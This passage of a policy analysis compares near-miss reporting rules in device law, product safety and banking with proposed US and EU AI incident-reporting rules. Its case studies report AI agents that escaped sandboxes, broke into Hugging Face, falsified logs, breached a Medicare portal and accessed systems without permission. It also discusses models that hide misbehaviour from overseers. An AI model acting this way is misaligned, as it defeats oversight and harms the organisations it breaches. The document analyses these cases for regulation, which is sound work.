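
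Without tested risk models like the NRC's, an AI agency would have to rank those reports by how many safeguards remained, so each report should state which other safeguards were working at the time.

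## The "could have caused harm" test in medical device and product safety law

Manufacturers of medical devices and consumer products face counterfactual tests, which require them to report a fault because of what it could have done or could do next time. They often have no specific standard to check a fault against, whereas nuclear operators can check a broken pump against the terms of their licence, and air traffic controllers can compare the distance between aircraft on radar with the legal minimum.

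Suppose an infusion pump is giving an intensive care patient a drug that maintains their blood pressure. A battery fault stops the pump, and the alarm doesn't sound. A nurse at the bedside happens to see the screen go dark and swaps the pump within a minute, so the patient is unharmed.

### What the company has to judge

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a medical device manufacturer to report a malfunction if a recurrence, in that device or a similar one it sells, would be "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" (21 CFR Part 803). The manufacturer has 30 days to report. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) applies this test even when someone, such as a nurse, intervenes in time to prevent harm.

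The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), has wider wording. An "incident" can be a malfunction, a decline in performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer or an undesirable side-effect. It is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The pump's manufacturer would have 15 days to report. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 30 days for less critical cases, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025).

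The two laws also differ on how serious the potential harm must be. In the US, an injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The EU also counts temporary harm, such as a longer stay in hospital. If a stopped pump could at worst extend a patient's hospital stay by a night, only the EU would require a report.

Product safety laws work differently because they start from the product. They cover consumer goods and would not normally apply to a hospital pump, but imagining that they did makes their tests easy to compare. Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces, requires companies to report a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard". Under the CPSC's rules, whether a hazard is substantial can depend on the pattern of the defect, the number of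 defective products sold and the severity of the risk (CPSC, 2019). If engineers had found the battery fault on a test bench, the company would have had to report it even if no pump had yet stopped in a hospital. Section 15(b) is therefore a hazard trigger, and a near miss matters under it only as evidence of a defect.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to report hazards and serious harm, but has no separate requirement to report near misses. Under Article 9, a manufacturer must notify authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a product is dangerous, even if no accident has happened. Under Article 20, it must also notify them of accidents that killed someone or seriously affected their health.

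| Law | What the company must judge | The pump that the nurse caught |
|---|---|---|
| US device rule | Would the malfunction be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred? | Report within 30 days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Did the incident lead to a serious outcome, or might it have done so, or might it still? | Report within 15 days |
| US section 15(b) | Is there a defect, and could it create a substantial risk of injury? | Report if the stoppage points to such a defect |
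| EU product safety, Article 9 | Is the product dangerous in normal or foreseeable use? | Report if the stoppage shows that it is |
| EU product safety, Article 20 | Did the product cause death or serious harm? | No report |

### How regulators limit the judgement

Regulators have ruled out many of the arguments a manufacturer could use to avoid reporting the pump. The manufacturer might argue, for example, that the fault was a fluke, that nurses are usually nearby, or that most patients would survive a short interruption.

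The FDA presumes that a malfunction will happen again, so the manufacturer has to judge only whether a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA counts any chance that is "not remote" as "likely". A one-in-fifty chance of death would be called unlikely in ordinary speech, but it is hardly remote. A malfunction is also reportable if the device fails at its essential function in a way that could cause serious harm, as the pump did.

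In Europe, under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), which is not legally binding, a manufacturer must consider what might have happened in "less fortunate" circumstances, such as if nobody had intervened or the patient had been more vulnerable. If the manufacturer cannot exclude a serious outcome, it must treat the incident as serious. So even if the pump had been giving fluids to a healthy young man, its manufacturer would have to consider the intensive care patient.

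"Cannot exclude" is a very low threshold. It is workable in European device law partly because other conditions must be met first. There must be an incident, which for most devices means that the device did not perform as the manufacturer intended. A nurse's mistake does not count unless the device's design contributed to it. Known side-effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified go into trend reports instead.

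Once a malfunction has caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA also presumes that it is likely to do so again if it recurs. The manufacturer must then report each recurrence, even if a nurse catches it before anyone is hurt. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury from that malfunction, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the chance of one is remote. The presumption replaces a hard prediction with a fact that an inspector can check, but it applies only after someone has died or been seriously injured.

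The laws differ most on who decides unclear cases. In the US, a company need not report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that a recurrence would not be likely to do serious harm. The FDA counts physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as qualified, and does not require them to be independent of the company. If a surgeon and a colleague disagree about whether a device malfunctioned, the manufacturer must investigate both views, but then makes the decision itself.

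Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer that is still unsure whether an incident is reportable when the deadline arrives must report it. If it later establishes the cause and finds the event was not serious, it can close the file as non-reportable. National authorities can also overrule a manufacturer after hearing about an incident from a nurse or patient, but this check depends on someone outside the company having seen what happened.

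The CPSC's staff give companies even simpler advice, "when in doubt, report", because usually no one knows how likely or serious an injury is when a defect first appears. A company has 24 hours to report once it has reportable information. According to the CPSC, a company that is truly unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so the company gains nothing by delaying the investigation.

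### Uneven reporting

Companies still report differently under these limits. The FDA's guidance includes a question from a manufacturer that had for several years reported every case in which surgery was delayed. The FDA replied that a delay is not reportable in itself. A delay is not reportable if the surgical team set out the wrong size of device and the patient stayed stable, but it may be reportable if a suture broke, even if the patient waited just as long and was just as well afterwards. A manufacturer that had understood this from the start would have filed fewer reports about the same operations.

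The FDA has also wavered on the two-year presumption, which it adopted in 1997, left out of a 2013 draft and restored in 2016 (Haynes Boone, *Final Guidance Sheds Light on Medical Device Reporting Requirements*). Over-reporting seems common under section 15(b). The CPSC acknowledges that many of the reports it receives need no corrective action, because its staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard. Such reports are to be expected when companies are advised to report if in doubt, and they may be worth accepting.

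None of this measures how often companies get the test wrong. Under-reporting is especially hard to measure, because a manufacturer that decides not to report sends the agency nothing. The FDA partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to record how they reached each decision, including decisions not to report, and to let its inspectors read and copy the files. An inspector can then find a near miss that the company wrongly dismissed, though perhaps years later.

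### Adding "might have led" to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the one in device law but is much narrower, because it covers only incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm and omits those that "might have led or might lead" to it.

AI products that are medical devices already face the wider test. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and a radiologist spots it, the manufacturer probably has to report the error, since European guidance treats a missed or delayed diagnosis as indirect harm. A general-purpose chatbot that made the same mistake would normally fall outside device law, and its developer would not have to report the mistake under the AI Act. This gap may last, because the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to leave more regulation of AI devices to device law, according to Medical Device Network.

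With a "could have caused harm" test, the AI Act would cover the case of the agent that tried to delete a hospital's treatment schedule and failed only because of a backup. It could also cover the agents' escape from a sandbox before they attacked anyone, if the Act's exclusion for research and testing did not apply. Supporters of near-miss reporting have these cases in mind.

A "could have caused harm" test would also cover many other cases under the EU AI Act. The Act lists infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights as a harm. A hiring system that ranks a qualified woman too low might have led to unlawful discrimination if the recruiter had not corrected it. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems to catch such errors. If companies had to assess every case as if no one had intervened, as device manufacturers must, each correction could become a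 serious incident, so the companies with the most attentive staff would file the most reports.

Automated safeguards raise the same problem. The 2023 device guidance gives intervention by a third party as an example of good fortune, which fits the nurse but not a backup battery inside the pump. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026), a compliance company's summary of the current version, advises manufacturers to disregard alarms and backup systems as well. If a chatbot developer had to disregard its own filters, it would have to report every request for help with a pathogen that they blocked. An AI law with a "might have led" test would therefore need to specify which safeguards a company must disregard. A list of reportable events, like the one used in European aviation, would avoid the question.

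### Recurrence in an AI model

When a pump's battery fails, engineers can reasonably expect a recurrence to involve the same fault in another pump, attached to another patient. When an AI model fails, both the fault and the setting can be different the next time.

The same model can respond differently to the same request because most systems generate text partly at random. A developer may therefore be unable to reproduce a dangerous output that will recur in use. If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, a developer who repeats the request 1,000 times has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. But if customers run the model 100 million times a day in similar circumstances, it will fail about 1,000 times daily. The FDA's presumption of recurrence therefore suits AI well, because being unable to reproduce a failure would not excuse a developer from reporting it.

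Now suppose that one in 1,000 of those failures seriously injures someone, or about one injury a day. Under the device rule, the company considers what a single recurrence would do, and it could argue that a chance of one in 1,000 is remote. The FDA gives no figure for what counts as remote. Section 15(b) also takes into account the number of people exposed, so a fault that injures someone every day would plainly be reportable. A test that ignores exposure misses much of the danger from software used on this scale.

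The variety of uses for a general-purpose model is a harder problem. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop may only waste computing time if it is sorting photographs, but it could kill someone if it controls a hospital's pumps. If the developer has to assume the more dangerous setting, almost any failure could be serious, because someone may be using the model in a hospital. But if the developer has to consider only the setting where the failure occurred, it can dismiss a warning that is very important to another customer.

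The FDA generally treats devices as "similar" if they share the same basic design, intended use and regulatory category. An AI law could take a middle course by limiting the comparison to systems that run on the same model with similar permissions and for similar purposes. The failure with the photographs would then be reportable if other customers used agents that could delete files they needed, but not merely because a hospital might one day buy the model. Developers would still have to know roughly how their customers were using the model, and those that sell access to a model often know little about this.

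It is also unclear what counts as a malfunction. The FDA defines one as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, but a general-purpose model has few specifications, so its developer could describe a dangerous answer as ordinary variation. Section 15(b) handles this better because a product made as designed can still be defective. The CPSC's examples of defects include a kite that conducts electricity and could touch a power line, and a garage fan that is advertised as clearing carbon monoxide but fails to switch on. A kitchen knife is not defective, because its sharpness makes it useful. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts might be more like the knife when it writes fiction, but more like the fan when its developer sells it for checking drug doses.

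The presumption after a first serious case would require less of this judgement. If an agent's failure to stop had once injured someone, its developer would have to report every later failure of that kind for two years. But developers replace models much faster than hospitals replace pumps. Unless the presumption carried over to the next model, a developer could end it by releasing a new model, without showing that it had fixed the fault.

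## How a near-miss clause for AI could be written

Two bills before the US House of Representatives would require reports of some AI events that have hurt nobody. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, includes a counterfactual test like those in medical device law, so a developer would have to judge what would probably have happened with worse luck. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, adopts SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident without a counterfactual test, but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so developers would have to report earlier in the chain of events.

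Neither bill is close to becoming law. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicyRisk reports that two California Democrats became cosponsors in August. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation notes that it went to the same committee and to the science committee. Neither bill appears to have had a vote. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

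### Prevented only by luck

The near-miss clause in Moran's bill has three conditions. An incident or harm of a kind listed elsewhere in the bill must have been "reasonably likely to occur". It must have been serious enough to threaten national security or public safety. And it must have been prevented only by "circumstances unrelated to" the developer's own safeguards. The bill's examples of such circumstances are the conduct of a third party, a user's lack of capability or intent to do harm, and "other fortuity".

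Suppose a chatbot gives a student accurate, hard-to-find instructions for making a virus spread more easily. The student has no laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone, so no one is harmed. Under the clause, the developer would probably have to report this within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had happened. The clause would not apply if the developer's filter had blocked the answer. Arguably, it would not apply even if the filter had cut the answer off after nine of the ten steps, because luck would no longer be the only thing that prevented harm.

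Harm was never likely with the student in the example, so the clause's wording makes sense only if the developer imagines a more dangerous student, and the bill doesn't specify how much more dangerous.

There is a good case for limiting the clause to events in which only luck prevented harm. A safeguard that worked once will often work again, but nobody can count on the next user being harmless. European aviation's scoring scheme reflects this by giving a near-collision 100 times as much weight when only luck prevented the collision as when collision-avoidance systems did. The limit also reduces the number of reports, since developers would not have to report every dangerous request their filters block.

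The drawback is that the clause does not distinguish between an event stopped by the last layer of safeguards and one stopped by the first. In a hypothetical example, a developer has three independent safeguards, each of which stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first safeguard stops 900, the second 90 and the third 9. The remaining attempt either does harm or fails by luck.

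Moran's near-miss clause would require at most one report from those 1,000 attempts. A rule that also covered every attempt that reached the last safeguard would require ten. The extra nine reports would show the regulator how often only one safeguard remained. They could also reveal that the safeguards were less independent than the developer believed. If the second safeguard shared a weakness with the first and so failed half the time, 50 attempts would reach the third instead of ten.

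The clause also gives a developer a reason to credit its own safeguards when an attack fails. Attacks often fail for several reasons at once, and a developer that identified just one of its safeguards among those reasons could conclude that it had nothing to report.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance that defines a "control near-miss", has no such limit, so an event can qualify whatever stopped it. This wording preserves lessons from events stopped by the last safeguard, but it relies on the words "reasonably foreseeable" to exclude trivial events. That is easier to accept in a voluntary scheme, where a company that misjudges an event doesn't face a fine.

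### Attempts to evade oversight

The limit to luck matters less for misbehaving models, because a separate clause in Moran's bill covers many of the same events. It requires reports of behaviour which suggests that a model is "attempting" to escape oversight, mislead the people who test or run it, get round its safeguards, avoid being shut down or reach systems it has no permission to use. Such attempts must be reported even if a safeguard blocks them. Another clause covers attempted thefts of model weights that had a credible prospect of success. The near-miss clause therefore matters mainly for harm that people might do with a model's help.

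The behaviour clause has no severity threshold. An agent that gets a permission error and looks for another way to finish its task is arguably circumventing a safeguard. A developer facing fines of up to $2 million a day might report every such case. The bill requires the Commerce Department to issue guidelines within 180 days and to minimise undue reporting burden, so officials could add a threshold.

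The clause's exclusion for tests is much narrower than California's. It applies only if the behaviour comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The last condition leaves almost nothing excluded, because developers run these evaluations to find out how a model might behave in deployment. The more realistic the test, the harder it is to exclude the result. A regulator might welcome this, since realistic tests give the best warnings, but it would make much routine red-teaming reportable.

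### Loss of control without injury

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. California's law requires a report only once someone has died or been injured as a result. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require developers to report loss of control even if no one was injured. It keeps California's conditions for reporting deception and catastrophic harm, and it does not cover failed thefts.

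This approach has the same advantage as European aviation's list, because the developer has to establish what happened without estimating what might have happened. But it depends on a clear definition of the event, and the bill does not define "loss of control". The vagueness mattered less in SB 53, where the injury requirement excluded most events whatever the phrase meant. The FRONTIER Act removes that requirement without replacing it.

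*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, and asks the sponsors to define it that way. A developer's lawyers could argue instead that a company loses control only when it can no longer shut the model down. They could point out that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control" of its developer or user, and that the different wording suggests losing control means something more.

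The Commerce Department might not be able to settle the question. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the department's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the bill doesn't tell the department to define this term. Developers who are unsure what the term covers could be slow to report. Herbosch, writing for LawAI, suggests that similar uncertainty about the EU AI Act may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

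Congress could borrow the definition of a control incident used by NIST, NSA and CISA, which depends on "significant uninstructed actions". Under that definition, a developer could lose control of a model and still be able to switch it off. The agencies do not treat actions as uninstructed if an attacker directed them, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page that the agent reads, so the law would need a separate clause to require reports of hijacked agents. The agencies also leave a severity scale to future work, so "significant" would still need a definition.

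### Four cases

The table assumes that both bills were in force and covered the models involved. The third column applies the agencies' voluntary definitions.

| Event | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Voluntary federal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Report, under the behaviour clause | Probably report, but "loss of control" is undefined | Control incident |
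| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications on a live government site | Doubtful; depends on what the model was "attempting" | Depends on "loss of control" | Control incident if "significant" |
| OpenAI's agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | Probably report, for unauthorised access | Depends on "loss of control" | Control incident if nobody directed the breach |
| A model tries to escape during a test and a safeguard blocks it | Report, unless the exclusion for tests applies | No report, unless the deception clause applies | Near miss if escape was a foreseeable risk |

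OpenAI might try to exclude the Hugging Face intrusion from Moran's bill by arguing that its test was designed to elicit hacking. The argument would be weak, because the test was not designed to make agents leave the sandbox or falsify their logs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the intrusion would count as loss of control on the Canary Institute's reading. It might count even on the narrower reading, since OpenAI could not have stopped an attack it had not noticed. Either bill would have closed the gap in California's law. A report would still have come too late to warn Hugging Face, because the deadlines start only when the developer learns of the event, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then.

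The visa applications are harder to classify. Hoefer recounts that the model turned to the live form because the practice copy failed to load. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The August applications suggest that Anthropic either had not noticed the first one or had not fixed its cause. The government processed none of the 20, and the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

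This case would meet the luck condition in Moran's near-miss clause, because no Anthropic safeguard prevented harm. It would probably fail the severity condition, since a few incomplete visa forms pose little threat to national security. It also fits the behaviour clause poorly, because anyone can open the form and the model seems to have been trying to finish its task, with no sign of an attempt to escape oversight.

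The fictional agent that deleted a hospital's treatment schedule would probably fall outside both bills for a similar reason, even after a patient had become seriously ill. It mistook live records for test data and was not trying to evade anyone. Both bills are aimed mainly at stolen weights, catastrophic misuse and models that resist control. A law meant to cover ordinary mistakes by powerful agents would need another clause.

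Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June 2026 but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This was a small harm event, but the FRONTIER Act might not require a report of it. If a developer's agent broke into an organisation's systems, neither bill's reporting duty would require the developer to tell that organisation.

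The two bills differ most clearly when a model tries to escape its sandbox and is blocked. Moran's bill would treat the attempt as a warning about the model, while the FRONTIER Act would normally require no report until a model got out.

A clause between the two could cover any event in which an agent, without instruction, gets past a safeguard that its developer relied on to prevent serious harm, whether or not another safeguard then stops it. This would have included the Hugging Face agents leaving the sandbox, but not an attempt that the first safeguard blocked. The visa case would depend on whether the instruction to use a practice form counted as a safeguard. As with nuclear plants, the developer would need to list its safeguards in advance, because otherwise it could deny having relied on the one that failed.

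### Mandatory or voluntary

In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, Zaheed Kara recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and extending the duty to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara's main evidence is that several jurisdictions already required incident reports, yet the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators. For example, a review at Anthropic found three instances in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to companies, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

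These cases are good evidence that the existing mandates miss serious events, but weaker evidence that voluntary reporting fails, because some of the disclosures were voluntary. Still, a company that discloses voluntarily chooses when to do it and how much to reveal, and nobody can count the events that companies did not disclose.

Supporters of a hybrid system would make reporting mandatory only for the most serious events. Dixon and Frase, who proposed the hybrid model, leave the types of reportable incident to later work. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. She would make reporting voluntary for near misses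 and operational failures. A third House bill, described in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, could supply the voluntary part through a NIST-run programme that collects reports of AI flaws and failures in a national database.

A hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting would cost less and could accept reports too vague for a mandate to define. But the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have fallen under the voluntary half, since it killed nobody and, as far as is known, disrupted no critical infrastructure. AI developers also lack the incentive that leads pilots in the United States to report voluntarily.

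The two positions overlap, since Jeanmarie's mandatory list already includes threats, which may not have harmed anyone yet. A law could require reports of near misses that might have led to a catastrophe and leave reporting of the rest voluntary. It would need a test to separate the two kinds, and checking whether a safeguard failed would be easier than judging what harm could have followed.

### Cost, lawsuits and concealment

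Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and might produce little useful information. He would focus the requirements on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. His criticism applies to the behaviour clause in Moran's bill, which could require developers to report many trivial workarounds. It applies much less to the near-miss clause, which is so narrow that it might produce too few reports.

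Thierer also warned that reporting could lead to litigation. Jeanmarie replied that it would reduce the risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned could show a court that it had behaved reasonably. This is true of a company that fixes its problems promptly. But a candid report also records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that this could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

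Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer in court or in an administrative proceeding, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for the underlying event if someone proved it from other information. Engineers' logs and most internal reviews would stay available to plaintiffs, because companies do not create them solely for the report. Near-miss reports would be legally safer to file, but a cautious lawyer might still advise engineers to write down as little as possible. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no comparable protection. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

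Reporting duties could also lead to models that hide their escape attempts. *Congress moves at tech pace* supports the FRONTIER Act but warns that a developer's reported escapes could fall either because training stopped the model from trying or because the model now tries only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress to a regulator. The second could happen unintentionally, because developers can train only against misbehaviour they detect, and that training may favour misbehaviour they don't detect.

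Developers already have commercial reasons to train away visible misbehaviour, so a reporting duty would add to an existing pressure. The commentary also treats the danger as a reason to start collecting reports now, while models still misbehave openly. The deception clause is meant to cover models that hide what they do, but developers can report only the deception they discover.

The trigger for reporting affects how strong the pressure is. If only successful escapes are reportable, a developer can reduce its reports by building a better sandbox, which does not teach the model anything about hiding. If every attempt is reportable, a better sandbox does not reduce reports, so the developer has to change the model's behaviour or look less closely for attempts. This is another reason to exempt attempts that the first safeguard stops, even though some of them would have been useful warnings.

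## Reporting attempted misuse, and the example of bank reports on suspicious activity

If someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen and the developer's filter blocks the answer, Moran's near-miss clause would not require a report, because the safeguard worked. But the person may still want the pathogen and can try another company's model. A law that aimed to catch such people would need to require developers to report users they suspect.

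US banks have had a reporting trigger of this kind since the 1990s. Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other financial businesses now file almost five million suspicious activity reports a year. Most of the arguments about reporting AI users have already come up in banking.

### From alert to report

The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers completed and attempted transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must report one if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things:

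- the money comes from crime, or someone is trying to hide that it does
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the anti-laundering rules
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation

Other thresholds apply to suspected crimes against or through the bank. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, banks must report these crimes if they involve at least $5,000 and the bank can identify a suspect, or at least $25,000 if it can't. Banks must report suspected crimes by their own insiders regardless of the amount.

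Suppose a café that normally deposits $3,000 in cash a week starts depositing $9,500 three times a week and wiring most of it abroad the next day. The bank's software flags the account and an analyst reviews it. A new catering contract might explain the extra cash, but not why each deposit falls just below $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash automatically. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank sends a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN adds the report to a database that investigators can search, though they may never open it.

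The bank has 30 days to file a report after first detecting facts that may justify one, or 60 if it has no suspect. If the crime is still going on, it must also telephone the police or another suitable agency immediately. It may not tell the café about the report, and must refuse to hand the report over even under a subpoena. This secrecy keeps a guilty customer from moving the money, though it also means an innocent customer can't correct a mistake.

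"Reason to suspect" is a version of the "should know" standard, so a bank can't avoid the duty to report by not looking. The rule also protects a bank from liability to its customers for reporting them, but not from liability for failing to report, so filing is the safer choice in almost every doubtful case.

### What investigators do with the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It doesn't give the share of reports that anyone acted on, but it includes data from two of the agencies that use them.

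At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 88.6 percent of the cases opened that year had at least one bank filing about the main subject, but only 11.7 percent started from a filing. Investigators therefore seem to use the database mostly to look up people they already have reason to investigate, and much less often to find new suspects.

Of the IRS cases that began with a filing, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent with a report of a large cash transaction, which requires no suspicion. Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these cash reports. Per report filed, a suspicious activity report was more than 40 times as likely to start a case as a cash report. Fixed, measurable triggers work well in aviation, but in banking an analyst's judgement evidently adds a lot of information.

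In the FBI's figures, the closest comparison to people seeking weapons is the subjects of its international terrorism programme. They appeared in 636 suspicious activity reports during the year, or about one in every 7,500 filed. Other agencies also investigate terrorism, so the full number of relevant reports is higher, but it is probably still a very small share of the total.

Surveys of users give more favorable results. In a FinCEN survey, 86 percent of respondents had used the data to open a new investigation or examination, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 72 percent of personnel at six law enforcement agencies had used bank filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both surveys measured whether investigators found the database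 useful, and it could be very useful even if they never looked at most of the reports in it.

The banks' own figures suggest that much of this work never helps an investigation. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 of its members. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept count, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so 4 percent probably understates how often they use the reports.

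Banks routinely file suspicious activity reports on cannabis businesses because these businesses, though legal in many states, have remained illegal under federal law. In about 80 percent of these reports, the bank merely notes that its customer sells marijuana and flags nothing suspicious, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

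Regulators have started to reduce defensive filing. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators told banks that they don't have to report a customer merely because cash deposits come close to $10,000, or record why they decided not to file. Dropping that record saves work, but FDA inspectors use the same kind of record to find near misses that a device manufacturer wrongly dismissed. The rule itself had not changed by August 2026. FinCEN credits its deregulatory efforts with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, but savings don't show whether the remaining reports are better.

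### The crying-wolf model

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explains why punishing banks for missed reports can make the reporting system less informative. The bank knows how suspicious each transaction looks, while the government sees only what the bank reports and can investigate only some of it. The bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but an unnecessary report requires only extra paperwork.

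A bank that wants to minimise its costs will report a transaction whenever the chance that it is laundering, multiplied by the expected fine for missing it, exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose filing costs $200 and the expected fine is $2,000. The bank will report any transaction with more than a 10 percent chance of being laundering. If the expected fine rises to $200,000, it will report any transaction with more than a 0.1 percent chance.

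Suppose the bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50 percent chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 5 percent chance and 10,000 with a 0.5 percent chance. Investigators have time to investigate 100 reports and can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

| Expected fine for a missed launderer | Reports filed | Launderers among them | Launderers found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
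| $2,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $20,000 | 1,100 | 100 | about 9 |
| $200,000 | 11,100 | 150 | 1 or 2 |

Under the highest fine, banks report three times as many launderers as under the lowest, but investigators catch almost none of them. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, so that filing a weak one costs the bank money. The fine can't be zero, because banks would then have no reason to report.

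He found the US evidence consistent with the model, but that is weaker support than a test would provide. The assumption that investigators can't sort the reports is also too strong. Reports contain names and descriptions, so a detective who searches for a particular suspect loses little if the database also holds a million weak reports about other people. The model therefore fits reports meant to alert investigators to a new threat much better than reports stored for later searches. This matters for AI because a report about someone trying to build a weapon is useful mainly as an alert.

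### What AI developers report now

AI developers already refer some users to the police under rules they write themselves. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process much like a bank's. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for further investigation. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

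OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any particular figures.

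OpenAI also publishes accounts of misuse it has disrupted. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes scam networks. These accounts can help other companies learn what to look for, but OpenAI chooses which cases to include.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, though it doesn't require them to search for it. The material itself is illegal, so a reviewer usually needs to judge only what it shows, whereas a reviewer of a violent conversation has to judge what the user intends to do.

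### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell them. After the killings, it found that the shooter had opened a second account.

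O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in the first account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because users may not mention a target, method or date, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company had begun revising the criteria months before the shooting, but the letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old ones. A law that lowered a reporting threshold could require such a review.

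British Columbia's premier called for a consistent national threshold. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, agreed that a reporting rule should be considered but said it is "really hard to write this appropriately" (Joannou (2026)). In a story carried by 620 CKRM, she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

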